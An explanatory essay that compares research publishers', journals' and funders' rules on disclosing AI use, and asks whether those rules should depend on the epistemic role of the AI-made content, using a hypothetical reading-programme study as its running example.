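# Should AI-use disclosure depend on the epistemic role of the content?

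## What AI-use disclosure is for, and what epistemic role means

In an AI-use disclosure, the people responsible for a document state how AI contributed to it. Most disclosures appear in research papers, and journals began to require them in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Some are a single line, but Kretschmer (2026) gave a fuller one in *On AI Disclosures*, an essay on mathematical publishing. Kretschmer used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall words from their definitions and help with the bibliography, and wrote all of the prose without it.

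*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a consultation draft for a common standard across research fields, counts as disclosure any information about AI's contribution that an article gives for the sake of transparency. A line in the methods section that names the transcription software therefore qualifies, even without a separate disclosure heading.

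### Who reads a disclosure, and when

Editors are the first to read an AI-use disclosure. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), advises journals to ask about AI use at submission, and authors to describe it in both the cover letter and the paper. Peer reviewers may read the disclosure next. Under the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, authors state which elements of the work AI generated, and editors and reviewers judge whether that use is appropriate.

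Ordinary readers see the disclosure statement after publication, and sometimes it matters only years later. In the International Science Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025), Kari Weaver and Bert Seghers note that if a model turns out to be faulty, readers can use these statements to work out which papers relied on it. They add that research integrity committees need to know how authors used AI when someone alleges a breach. The medical editors of the ICMJE warn in *Use of AI by Authors* that nondisclosure may itself count as misconduct in some circumstances.

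These audiences do not all need the same disclosure. In *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Aldawsari (2026) proposes that authors tell editors about every use of AI, and tell readers more the likelier it is that AI influenced the science.

### Three purposes

Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) set out the three usual reasons for disclosure in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*. The first is that disclosure stops researchers from taking credit for work that a machine did. The second is that readers who know a chatbot wrote a paragraph can check it for the tool's known faults, such as invented references. The third is that some journals ban certain uses of AI, and editors cannot apply a ban without knowing what the authors did.

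Hosseini and colleagues list these reasons to argue that none of them justifies a duty to disclose help with grammar, style and readability. Some of them had earlier supported such a duty, but the group now thinks the credit due to a language tool is falling below the level that calls for acknowledgement, as it did long ago for word processors. A blanket line about improved readability does not help readers identify which sentences to distrust, and no journal bans language help, so editors have no rule to apply. The argument covers only this kind of help, and they say explicitly that it does not extend to text that AI writes from scratch.

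*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) adds accountability, because a disclosure gives investigators a record to work from, and public trust. In the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Weaver, Seghers and colleagues reported that the first consultation on the common standard included much discussion of which purpose should come first. The order matters because a use of AI can matter much more for one purpose than for another. An AI-proposed hypothesis raises a question of credit, but a reader can weigh the test of that hypothesis without knowing who thought of it. An error in a machine-made transcript can change a finding, though hardly anyone wants credit for typing.

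### From bans to lists of uses

The first rules dealt mostly with authorship. Several papers named ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in November 2022, and in January 2023 Thorp (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, announced that the Science journals would accept no AI authors and no AI-generated text or figures. The ban exempted data sets that researchers generate with AI on purpose, according to a passage quoted by Becker's Hospital Review in *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. Springer Nature also barred AI authors but told researchers to document their use of the tools, according to NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023). Later that year, as Hosseini and colleagues recount, Science moved to permitting disclosed use, and Nature exempted AI copy editing of human-written text. The rules of 2025 and 2026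 distinguish between uses of AI. In September 2025, the publishers' association STM released a classification of AI uses in preparing manuscripts, described in its *AI disclosure in research*. The medical editors added a section on AI to their recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026), and in July Weaver, McNeice and colleagues proposed a list of 18 research tasks. JAMA has since published separate permissions and prohibitions for references, clinical images, opinion articles and replies to reviewers, as Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI in Publishing*, an account of a panel of journal editors. The open-access publisher PLOS explained its revised rules on 2 December 2026 in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Policies in computer science have changed less. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around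 AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that the field's four main societies had each made between one and four revisions since early 2023, all minor.

### A study of a reading programme

Suppose a team of education researchers reports that a reading programme raised pupils' test scores. Schools chose whether to join, so the study is not a randomised experiment. The team also held 60 interviews with teachers.

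AI proposed the hypothesis, transcribed the interviews and coded them, which means sorting passages under themes such as "pupils read more at home". It filled in scores for pupils who had missed a test, 8% of all scores. It wrote the code for the regression, the statistical model that compares the two groups of schools while adjusting for other differences. It translated the draft into English and polished the prose. It also wrote the argument that the programme caused the gain.

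The authors could truthfully write that they used ChatGPT in preparing the paper. Mark Glickman, who chaired the editors' panel, observed that such a statement gives an editor little useful information if they don't say what they used it for.

### The six roles

The epistemic role of content is what it does to support a document's conclusions, as opposed to its format or length. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) There are six roles. You can find a passage's role by asking what would go wrong with the document if the passage were wrong.

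- Wording expresses content. Bad wording misleads readers about a claim that may be perfectly sound.
- Data reports observations. If it is false, the paper describes something that did not happen, and careful analysis afterwards does not help.
- Analysis turns data into results. A mistake here produces wrong numbers from right observations.
- Argument gives reasons for a conclusion. When it fails, the results stand but the conclusion does not follow.
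- An idea proposes a question, hypothesis or method. A wrong hypothesis does little harm, since the study exists to test it. A badly chosen method does more.
- Judgement is an assessment that readers accept because of the assessor's competence. If the assessor lacks that competence, they have no reason to accept it.

In the reading study the roles fall out as follows.

| What AI did | Main role | Possible second role |
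|---|---|---|
| Proposed the hypothesis | Idea | None |
| Transcribed 60 interviews | Data | None |
| Coded the interviews by theme | Analysis | Judgement, because readers rely on the coder's grasp of what teachers meant |
| Filled in the missing 8% of scores | Data | Analysis, because the scores are estimates |
| Wrote the regression code | Analysis | Idea, if the code settles which differences between schools to adjust for |
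| Translated the draft | Wording | Data, where the draft quotes teachers |
| Polished the prose | Wording | Argument, if a claim changes strength |
| Wrote the case for a causal reading | Argument | Wording |

Language editing can change what a paper claims. For example, a draft might contain the sentence "Pupils in programme schools went on to score higher," which a chatbot asked to make the prose livelier might change to "The programme raised pupils' scores." The new sentence is shorter and reads better, but it turns a reported difference into a causal claim. An honest disclosure of language editing could therefore leave readers unaware that AI had changed the paper's main claim.

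Estimating the missing scores is an ordinary statistical step, and readers who know about it will treat the estimates as analysis. But if the authors put the estimates, unmarked, in the same column as the real scores, readers will take them for observations. The editors' panel met the same problem with synthetic data, which a model generates to resemble real data. Yan and colleagues conclude that such data differ from fabrication when authors report their origin, justify their use, and do not present them as direct observation. So the role the numbers play depends partly on what the authors tell the reader.

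The same task can also have different epistemic roles in different fields. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues point out that language editing may be routine in some disciplines but substantive in philosophy, where changing a phrase can change the argument.

Some authors already separate roles in their disclosures without using the word. In *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, Seghers, Weaver and Perkins (2026) showed a conference audience a published statement from an interview study whose researchers had used AI to transcribe the recordings and group participants' job titles into four categories, but not for the thematic analysis or the writing. From two sentences, readers learn that the risk of machine error lies in the transcripts and the grouping.

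### Amount, stage, format and tool

People often sort AI use by features that are easier to see than its role, especially amount. Seghers and colleagues showed another statement in which the AI share was given as under 10% of the code and 25% of the manuscript for proofreading and editing. But a tenth of the code might draw the charts or compute the main result. In the reading study, polishing touched every sentence, while the causal argument takes up perhaps three paragraphs. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues considered a numerical threshold and rejected it because they saw no clear way to calculate what proportion of a study AI had influenced.

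Besides the epistemic role of the content, the human share of the work is still worth knowing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, at different levels of human involvement. Whatever the task, respondents saw less need for disclosure when the author led the work and checked the output closely.

The stage of work is also a poor substitute for epistemic role, because a single stage can include several roles. In the same survey, respondents thought disclosure usually necessary when AI proposes hypotheses and rarely necessary when it finds relevant literature, though both tasks belong to the idea-generation phase. A proposal in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) exempts the brainstorming stage altogether, on the ground that early ideas do not affect reproducibility. The reading team would then not have to say where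 its hypothesis came from. That may be fine for evaluating the work, but it also affects who gets credit for the hypothesis, which the proposal doesn't address.

Format means whether the content is text, image or code. An AI-made diagram of how the reading programme works explains something, but an AI-altered photograph of cells in a medical paper changes the evidence. For that reason, Yulin Hswen of JAMA opposed AI-generated or AI-enhanced images of human specimens and cells on the editors' panel. A single rule for all images would be too strict for the diagram or too lax for the photograph.

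Some publishers base disclosure rules on the type of tool. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* reports that Sage requires authors to disclose generative tools such as ChatGPT but not assistive ones such as Grammarly. This rule is easy to apply, but it made more sense when each product did one job. The reading team could have used one chatbot for everything in the table. Disclosures should still name the tool, since nobody can trace a faulty model without that information, but the name is a weak guide to whether authors need to disclose at all.

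### The question and four answers

In a recent survey, 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use, after which Oxford University Press revised its guidelines in September 2026 (Oxford University Press, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 2026). The question here is whether the duty to disclose should depend on the epistemic role of what AI contributed. People give four main answers, and each would produce a different disclosure statement for the reading study.

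One option is a uniform rule, which requires the same disclosure for every AI use. Paul Albert, co-editor of *Statistics in Medicine*, took roughly this view on the panel. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose policy Mohapatra and Pruthi reproduce, requires authors to disclose fully any AI use that creates content, and tells those in doubt to include a statement. Under a uniform rule, the reading team would list every row of the table, including polishing.

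A role-based rule makes the duty to disclose depend on the function the content serves. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues propose something close to this. They would require disclosure when AI substantively shapes or replaces human judgement or otherwise influences the research, and their test is whether a peer in the field would reasonably need to know. The requirement depends heavily on the meaning of "substantive", which rules define differently. The reading team would report the coding, the filled-in scores, the regression code and the causal argument, and could leave out the polishing as long as it changed no claim.

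The third answer focuses on what people checked rather than what AI did. A verification statement sets out what was checked, by whom and how, and what could not be checked. The team might report that one member compared ten of the 60 transcripts with the recordings. It would also have to report that nobody could compare the filled-in scores with real ones, because those pupils never sat the test. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) makes a related proposal, that researchers keep a short record during the work of which choices AI shaped, so that others can check those choices.

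The last answer is to require nothing special for AI and to treat it like any other tool or helper. *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026) partly supports this, advising authors to report AI tools in the methods section as rigorously as any other research instrument. This approach would still require disclosure. The reading team would have to describe its transcription and its treatment of missing scores whatever software it used. For the causal argument, the closest comparison is a person who drafts part of a paper without meeting the criteria for authorship. The medical editors already expect authors to acknowledge such people and specify what they contributed.

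## How journals, publishers and conferences sort AI use

The rules in force in late 2026 mix these four answers. Publishers tend to ask for disclosure of almost all AI use, as a uniform rule would, but they exempt a few uses and prohibit a few others, often depending on the role the content plays.

The table below sorts the current rules of four bodies by epistemic role. The bodies are the ICMJE, Elsevier (*Generative AI policies for journals*), Springer Nature (*AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*) and the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS). Reiter and Berinsky set out the AJPS rules in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* in April 2026. None of these bodies uses the six roles, so some row placements are debatable.

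| Role | Exempt | Authors declare, and where | Forbidden or discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Elsevier: basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation | ICMJE: acknowledgments. Elsevier: AI declaration. Springer Nature: AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper. AJPS: text or footnotes | Nothing |
| Data | Nothing | ICMJE and Elsevier: methods. Springer Nature: methods, with a pointer in the AI Use Declaration. AJPS: text or footnotes | Elsevier: invented or altered data, and AI changes to primary research images. Springer Nature: fabricated data |
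| Analysis | Nothing | The same places as for data | Elsevier: charts that do not derive from the data. Springer Nature: AI analyses presented as human work |
| Argument | Nothing | ICMJE: no separate rule, so acknowledgments, as writing help. Elsevier and Springer Nature: the end declaration | Elsevier: sections without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author. Springer Nature: core reasoning by AI without disclosure. AJPS: authors "should avoid" AI drafts of theory or interpretation |
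| Idea | Nothing | ICMJE: no place named. Elsevier: methods for study design. Springer Nature: disclosure of AI-suggested methods. AJPS: text or footnotes | Springer Nature: AI hypotheses presented as human work |
| Judgement | Nothing | Springer Nature: disclosure where AI influences an evaluation | Elsevier: AI in place of human expertise. Springer Nature: peer review delegated to AI |

Only help with wording is fully exempt from disclosure, and none of these bodies forbids it. The firmest prohibitions are on using AI for data. The outcomes therefore follow epistemic role fairly well, even though most of these bodies sort AI use by stage or by place in the paper. Argument fits worst, because it is written as prose, and rules for prose tend to treat AI help with argument as writing help.

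### The ICMJE: acknowledgments or methods

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that authors report AI help with writing in the acknowledgments, and AI use for data collection, analysis or figure generation in the methods.

The ICMJE treats AI use much as it treats human contributions. AI help with writing goes in the acknowledgments, as a human language editor's does, since editing alone does not make anyone an author. Collecting or analysing data can count towards authorship, but an author must also be accountable for the work. A chatbot cannot be accountable, so the ICMJE does not allow it to be listed as an author, and its analysis appears in the methods, as an instrument's would.

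The arrangement works for wording, data and analysis, but not for the reading team's causal argument. AI wrote that argument, so the disclosure would presumably go in the acknowledgments with the one for polishing, where few readers look when they weigh a claim. Figures have the opposite problem, because disclosures for a decorative diagram and a chart of the main result both go in the methods. The editors name no place for disclosing an AI-proposed hypothesis beyond "the appropriate section".

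One ICMJE rule on evidence bars authors from citing AI-generated material as a primary source, so they cannot cite a chatbot's summary of a trial in place of the trial itself. ICMJE's warning that nondisclosure may count as misconduct covers AI use in general and does not distinguish hidden proofreading from hidden data analysis. ICMJE revised its guidance on scientific misconduct in the same January 2026 update.

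### Elsevier: stage first, then the type of image

Elsevier divides AI use mainly by stage of work. Authors who use AI to prepare a manuscript report the tool, its purpose and the extent of their oversight in a separate declaration, which appears in the published article. Those who use AI in the research itself describe that use in the methods section, in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

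Under this scheme, the stage at which AI is used often matches the epistemic role of what it produces. The reading team would disclose the AI use in its regression code in the methods, because AI wrote the code as part of the research. If AI had only tidied the code's layout for an appendix, the team would disclose that in the declaration, because tidying doesn't change the results.

Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, along with specialist assistive technology used solely for accessibility. Authors must disclose other AI editing when it makes substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), a post introducing the August 2026 revision, also includes changes to content. This addition matters for edits like the one that could turn the reading team's reported difference into a causal claim,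 because they barely alter sentence structure. Authors relying on the policy's own wording could overlook such an edit, which Zhang's wording covers.

Matsubara (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" but not when it checks grammar, and argues that the criteria remain unclear. Oxford University Press asks authors to be transparent about "any significant use", which raises the similar problem of deciding what counts as significant.

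Elsevier's rules for images are more precise, and they come closest to sorting by epistemic role.

- Explanatory images include flow charts, timelines and schematic diagrams. Authors may use AI to make them if they say so in both the caption and the general declaration.
- Data visualisations include plots and heatmaps. Authors may use AI only when the picture derives directly from the data by reproducible methods, which they report in the methods section.
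- Primary research images include microscopy, radiology scans and patient photographs. Authors may not use AI to create or alter them. Even for brightness and contrast they must use established image-processing software.
- Graphical abstracts are pictures that summarise an article. Authors may not make them with general-purpose AI image generators, and Elsevier encourages dedicated illustration tools.

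Authors may still use AI to produce primary images when it is part of the research method, as in AI-assisted imaging, if they describe its use in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The prohibition is meant to exclude images that look like direct observations but are not.

Zhang explains that Elsevier separates types of image because they play different roles in an article. The rules get stricter from explanatory images to charts to primary images, as the images provide more of the evidence. Graphical abstracts are an exception, because Elsevier restricts them more than the diagrams inside an article even though it does not count them as part of the article's scientific content. Its reasons are that they combine many graphical elements and that dedicated illustration tools have well-defined licensing terms. Copyright therefore explains this rule better than trust does. The reading team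 could use a chatbot to draw a flow chart of the programme for the paper, but not a graphical abstract of the same study.

The JAMA Network also sorts partly by type of content. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the network's August revision of its guidance covers several AI use cases, explains when and how to disclose them, and gives reasons for the prohibitions.

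### Springer Nature: green, amber and red

Springer Nature's older policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, did not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing". As late as March 2026, its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* still exempted AI editing that only improved readability, grammar or formatting. Under the current guidance, authors should now declare AI copy editing. This change runs against the view of Hosseini and colleagues, who argued that language help was ceasing to be worth reporting.

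The reversal seems to be part of a new framework, which the publisher announced on 10 September 2026 in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*. The framework grades each use by risk, "not by tool type" (*Springer Nature journal policies*, 2026). The same three levels apply to authors, reviewers and editors.

Uses classed as green support expression, organisation or efficiency without influencing scholarly judgement, as when AI polishes language or suggests a structure for the manuscript. Amber uses may influence interpretation, framing or evaluation, for example when AI recommends a statistical test or drafts an explanatory summary. Red uses replace human judgement, produce output that nobody can verify, or conceal what AI did. To classify a use, authors consider whether AI introduced new intellectual content and whether people could check and undo what it did. Both criteria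 are close to epistemic role and apply equally well to text, code and numbers.

Some of the examples fit the questions badly. Data cleaning and the removal of duplicates are green, alongside polishing. If AI removes duplicate rows from the reading team's file, and two pupils at one school share a name and a score, one pupil's record is lost. The team can undo the error if it kept the original file, but a reader who sees only the cleaned file cannot notice it.

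The colours also leave it unclear when authors must disclose AI use. For green uses, the framework states that disclosure "enhances trust", which sounds optional, but the FAQ on the same page calls for a declaration of copy editing. Springer Nature's red examples include using a language model for core research reasoning "without disclosure" and presenting AI-generated conclusions as one's own, which suggests that disclosure would make such uses acceptable. But the September announcement gives "using AI to generate conclusions" as an example of what remains impermissible, with no mention of disclosure. The reading team could not tell whether its causal argument, openly attributed to AI, would be amber or red.

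Elsevier and Springer Nature have different rules on AI images. Springer Nature generally does not allow generative AI images, including scientific diagrams but not flow charts or simple graphs that contain no images. An AI-drawn schematic of a classroom session could appear in an Elsevier journal with a caption, but would usually be unacceptable at Springer Nature. A rule based only on epistemic role would treat the schematic leniently, because the study's evidence does not depend on it.

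### STM's nine activities

The publishers' association STM names nine activities in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). It leaves each publisher to decide which to permit, which authors must declare to editors and reviewers, and which they must declare to readers. Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum, who helped to develop the classification, stress that STM does not mean to recommend or harmonise policies.

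Five of STM's nine categories of AI use concern presentation: editing language, translating the manuscript, formatting data, formatting code and making purely illustrative images. The other four are drafting text, visualising results, gathering references, and presenting AI output as original research data from a non-machine source. STM's 2023 guidelines had already recommended that language editing need not be disclosed and that presenting AI output as original data be banned.

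STM's classification is organised by stage, since it omits AI use in research processes. Within the stage it covers, several boundaries still depend on epistemic role. STM lists what each activity does not include, and these exclusions largely determine how a use is classified. Formatting code counts as formatting only if the code still does the same thing afterwards. Making a graph from research data counts as visualisation, but making one with no basis in real data counts as passing off.

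The clearest example is the separation of data that AI has formatted from AI output presented as data. A column of pupils' test scores could look identical whether AI arranged real scores or generated them and the authors let readers believe they came from pupils. A rule that sorted by format would put both under "tables", but STM lists them as separate activities, so publishers can excuse the first and ban the second.

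The classification's weakness is that it leaves out so much. Of the eight things AI did in the reading study, only the translation, the polishing and the drafting of the causal argument count as manuscript preparation. The hypothesis, the transcripts, the interview coding, the filled-in scores and the regression code belong to the research process, and they include most of the contributions that could make the findings wrong.

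The filled-in scores are hard to classify. As a step in the research, they fall outside the classification. If the team printed them unmarked among the real scores, they would look like AI output presented as original data. Yet STM's example of that activity is content with no basis in original data, and these estimates presumably rest on other pupils' real scores. A publisher that adopted the nine activities would still have to decide whether this one covers the filled-in scores.

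### Political science and computer science

The AJPS rules require authors to disclose any AI tool they used for the manuscript or the research behind it, even for copy editing, and to describe the role it played. Authors must disclose this both in the paper and in a questionnaire at submission. They must name the provider and version of each tool, since the editors consider "ChatGPT" alone insufficient, and say who reviewed the output.

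Reiter and Berinsky ask authors to separate uses that directly shaped the content, such as collecting data or generating analysis code, from uses that supported the writing, such as proofreading and formatting. This roughly separates data and analysis from wording. But the editors also count "drafting or revising individual passages" as writing support, even though a single passage can contain a paper's whole argument.

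The AJPS covers some of that gap with a further rule that authors should avoid using AI to draft substantial elements of the manuscript, including the theoretical framework and the interpretation of results. The causal section of the reading study is an interpretation of results, so under this rule the team should not have given it to AI, even with disclosure. Of the four bodies in the table, the AJPS goes furthest in singling out argument. It does this by naming parts of a paper, which works in a discipline where most papers have a theory section but would work less well elsewhere.

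In computer science, the Association for Computing Machinery's policy, which Mohapatra and Pruthi reproduce, bases disclosure on whether AI created the content. It requires the same full disclosure for a generated background paragraph as for a generated proof, so the epistemic role of new content does not affect what must be disclosed.

The Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for research on language technology, took a different approach in January 2023, grading AI use in papers for that year's conference on a scale from wording to ideas. Authors did not have to report tools that polished their own text. They did have to say where they had used generated text for routine passages, such as descriptions of well-known concepts, and convince reviewers that they had checked it. If a model suggested a new research idea, the organisers advised authors to acknowledge it. They discouraged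 papers in which a model supplied both the ideas and the text, because a person who did that would be a co-author. The policy treated ideas as a separate category more than three years before the AJPS revision, but it was mostly about writing and so covered less of the research.

### Reviewers and editors

Journals also regulate how reviewers and editors use AI. A reviewer's report is mostly judgement, and editors rely on it because the reviewer knows the field. The publishers agree that AI should not replace that judgement. Elsevier allows reviewers to use AI to improve a report's language and structure or to help with a background literature search, but not for the evaluation. Springer Nature puts translating or clarifying a reviewer's comments in green and delegating the review in red. Both apply the same standard to editors' decisions.

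Reviewers must also disclose AI use. Elsevier requires them to name the tool and its purpose in their report, except for basic spelling and grammar checks. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the ICMJE also expects reviewers and editors to say which tool they used and why. PLOS's *Research integrity* describes how the publisher combined its AI rules for authors, editors and reviewers in 2026.

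The strictest rules for reviewers protect confidentiality and apply whatever the epistemic role of the content. Under the ICMJE recommendations, reviewers and editors should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly permit it. Elsevier limits reviewers to tools that do not retain, reuse, share or learn from what a user submits. Springer Nature extends the concern to AI detectors, some of which store uploaded texts and train on them. A reviewer who pastes a paragraph of an unpublished paper into a public chatbot breaks the rules even if the aim is only to fix the grammar of a comment.

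### The draft global standard

The consultation draft by Weaver, McNeice and colleagues covers the research process, which STM left out. McNeice worked on both. The draft is part of a World Conference on Research Integrity project, and the organisers plan to call the result the Vancouver Standard. A first consultation, from December 2025 to February 2026, covered what researchers need and what form a disclosure should take. Seghers and colleagues showed at the May 2026 conference that the organisers had offered several models, including a visual badge, free-form sentences and a fixed list of tasks with room for description. Respondents broadly supported a structured format.

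The second consultation paper therefore proposed 18 categories of research task, to be used when an AI contribution meets the draft's threshold for disclosure. The table groups the categories by the role each would most often play.

| Main role | Categories in the draft |
|---|---|
| Idea | Idea generation; hypothesis development; study design; data collection methodology; data analysis plan |
| Data | Data collection; data creation; data cleaning, preprocessing and auditing |
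| Analysis | Computer code; quantitative data analysis; qualitative data analysis; data visualisation |
| Wording | Translation; editing or rewriting, including reference lists |
| Depends on the use | Literature search; literature summarisation; figure or image generation; drafting manuscript or abstract text |

Most of the categories fall under a single role, although Weaver and colleagues chose them to represent tasks across the research life cycle. They left out tasks such as project management and funding acquisition because they considered AI use there unlikely to affect what an article reports. Individual fields could add sub-categories.

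Argument and judgement have no category of their own. The draft threshold mentions AI influence on the interpretation of results, but none of the 18 categories is called interpretation. The reading team would have to list AI help with its causal argument under drafting, along with any help with the abstract. The filled-in scores are also ambiguous, since they could count as data creation or preprocessing. The planned definitions may settle where the scores belong, but interpretation would still need a nineteenth category or a good enough free-text description.

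The draft also leaves open where in an article the disclosure should go. Authors could describe each AI use in the relevant section, as they would any other tool, so that machine transcription, for example, is mentioned alongside the interviews. Or they could gather everything in one statement, which is easier to find, easier to compare across articles with software, and can include uses that fit no existing section. Weaver and colleagues warn that a separate statement may lose its meaning away from the research context and could stigmatise AI by singling it out. Springer Nature already asks for both when authors use AI in research, with the details in the methods and a declaration at the end that points to them. The details in context are more useful to readers who want to know which role AI played. The closing statement mainly helps editors and people who study many papers at once.

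A missing disclosure is hard to interpret. Weaver and colleagues list four possibilities: the authors used no AI, used it in ways they did not consider substantive, used it substantively but did not disclose it, or never thought about the question. Many respondents to the first consultation therefore suggested a mandatory statement in every article. Authors who used no AI that meets the threshold would make a "null" declaration, much as authors now declare that they have no conflict of interest.

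Supporters expect this to remove the ambiguity and encourage honest reporting. The draft also lists objections, including the burden on authors, reviewers and publishers, the risk of stigma, and the chance that journals will create a permanent requirement to deal with a temporary phase. A null declaration would also be only as informative as the threshold for what must be declared. An author who considers an AI edit to be polishing could sign one in good faith even if the edit had strengthened a claim.

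Publishers and journals differ on whether every article must carry an AI disclosure statement. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, report that the medical journals *JCI* and *JCI Insight* now require an explicit statement in every published paper, and add that authors should not be penalized for using AI. The publisher Open Library of Humanities does not require its journals to print such a statement with each article (*OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, 2025).

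The second consultation ran until October 2026. As of early December, neither its results nor a draft of the Vancouver Standard appears to be public. In *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026) expected to refine a draft between late 2026 and early 2027. The standard will at first apply only to peer-reviewed articles. Weaver and colleagues think peer review reports, data sets, code and grant proposals also need shared expectations, but they judged that agreeing on articles was hard enough to begin with.

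## How research funders sort AI use

Grant applications report few results, though they may include pilot data. Applicants mostly try to convince assessors that their question is worth asking, that their plan will answer it and that their team can carry it out. CRANE (2026), a British network that funds cybersecurity research, listed nine points for applicants to cover in its June call. They include novelty, method, team and timeline, but not findings.

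Ideas matter more in a grant application than in a paper because the hypothesis is much of what a funder pays for. Judgement also matters more, because assessors have to rely partly on the applicants' view that, for example, nine months is long enough for the project or schools will agree to take part. Data matters less, though inventing pilot results would still be fabrication.

Suppose the reading team had applied for a grant before starting its study, and had used AI to propose the hypothesis, draft the plan for recruiting schools and translate the application into English. Funders differ greatly in what they would require the team to disclose.

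### Substantive and minimal use in Britain

The health charity Wellcome and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, give applicants the same examples of substantive and minimal AI use. The examples appear in Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* and UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. The substantive examples are helping to generate ideas or hypotheses, interpreting or summarising data and text, comparing literature, writing or refining code, and generating an abstract. The minimal examples are translating the application into English, improving the English, and formatting the text or cutting it to length.

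The minimal uses all concern wording, and most of the substantive ones concern ideas or analysis, so the division follows epistemic role fairly closely. Cutting to length is hard to classify. CRANE allows 1,500 words for its smallest grants, and a chatbot that shortens a 2,500-word draft to fit also determines which risks and caveats remain. Neither funder gives examples involving the work plan or the case for the team's competence. The reading team's hypothesis would fall under substantive use and its translation under minimal use, but the team would have to decide for itself how to classify the recruitment plan.

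The two funders differ on the duty to declare. Wellcome requires applicants to declare substantive use and lists failing to do so among the things they must not do, alongside faking citations. UKRI expects applicants to be transparent but describes the same examples as uses that "could be declared". If the reading team kept quiet about its hypothesis, it would break Wellcome's rules, but it is hard to say whether it would break UKRI's.

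Until 3 December 2024, UKRI told applicants not to cite the use of AI tools in developing an application, according to the change log in its *Generative artificial intelligence in application and assessment policy*. It then replaced that sentence with the expectation of transparency, citing "current sector good practice".

Seven British funders and funders' associations, including Wellcome and UKRI, also have a common position, which they revised in June 2026. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* puts all eight of its examples in one list of acceptable uses and doesn't separate substantive from minimal use. The funders call it best practice to acknowledge "any outputs" from generative AI, which seems to include translations. They leave binding requirements to each funder, but only three of the group's eight members had their own AI policies as of March 2026, according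 to *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*. Applicants to the other five have the joint statement, which is looser than a funder's own policy but asks them to acknowledge more.

### The NIH originality condition

The British funders forbid applicants to generate a whole application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". A single round of human editing might satisfy that rule. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, set a stricter test. For applications received from 25 September 2025, NIH does not treat those "substantially developed by AI", or containing sections that are, as applicants' original ideas, and does not consider them for funding (NIH, 2025, notice NOT-OD-25-132).

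NIH was responding partly to the volume of applications. It had evidence that AI tools had enabled some principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The same notice capped each investigator at six applications a year. The cap affects few people, since NIH's *Apply Responsibly* reports that only 1.3% of applicants exceeded six in 2024.

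When a funder requires disclosure, applicants may use AI as long as they say so. The NIH rule sets an originality condition instead, so disclosing AI use does not make an application eligible. Even a sound and novel hypothesis fails if it isn't the applicant's own. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, a federal misconduct office, and may also disallow costs, suspend the grant or terminate it.

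NIH has since added advice that fits awkwardly with this. In reminders written with the Office of Research Integrity, NIH (2026) tells researchers to describe clearly how they used AI in developing an application. It also accepts AI for editing and polishing text, and says it does not plan to raise concerns about responsible use. But applicants who report that AI drafted the section on significance give NIH a reason to reject the application, which it would otherwise have only if it detected the AI use.

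"Substantially" is hard to apply because NIH does not define it. It could refer to how much of the text AI produced or to how important AI's contribution was. In the reading team's application, the translation affected every word, while the hypothesis takes up one sentence. By amount, the translation is the problem, but the rule's wording suggests that originality of ideas counts, and by that standard the hypothesis matters far more.

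Enforcement tends to focus on how much AI was used. NIH says it will use technology that detects AI-generated content, and such tools examine text, not where an idea came from. A researcher who takes a chatbot's hypothesis and writes it up unaided would probably pass, while one who has an original idea but uses AI to polish the English might not.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, give some sense of what detection can find. They compared word frequencies in grant abstracts with those in human and AI-rewritten text to estimate the share of each abstract's sentences that a model had modified. For grants starting between 2023 and 2025, the estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and one at roughly 10–15%, which the researchers call substantive use. It is unclear whether NIH would consider an abstract in the higher cluster "substantially developed"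 by AI.

Their study also bears on originality, because it measured how far each abstract's content lay from the work that the same agency had funded the year before. Investigators' NIH awards were less distinctive when their abstracts showed more AI involvement. Awards with high involvement (the 75th percentile) ranked about 4 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement (the 25th). Style alone probably doesn't explain this, because the measure hardly changed when the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021.

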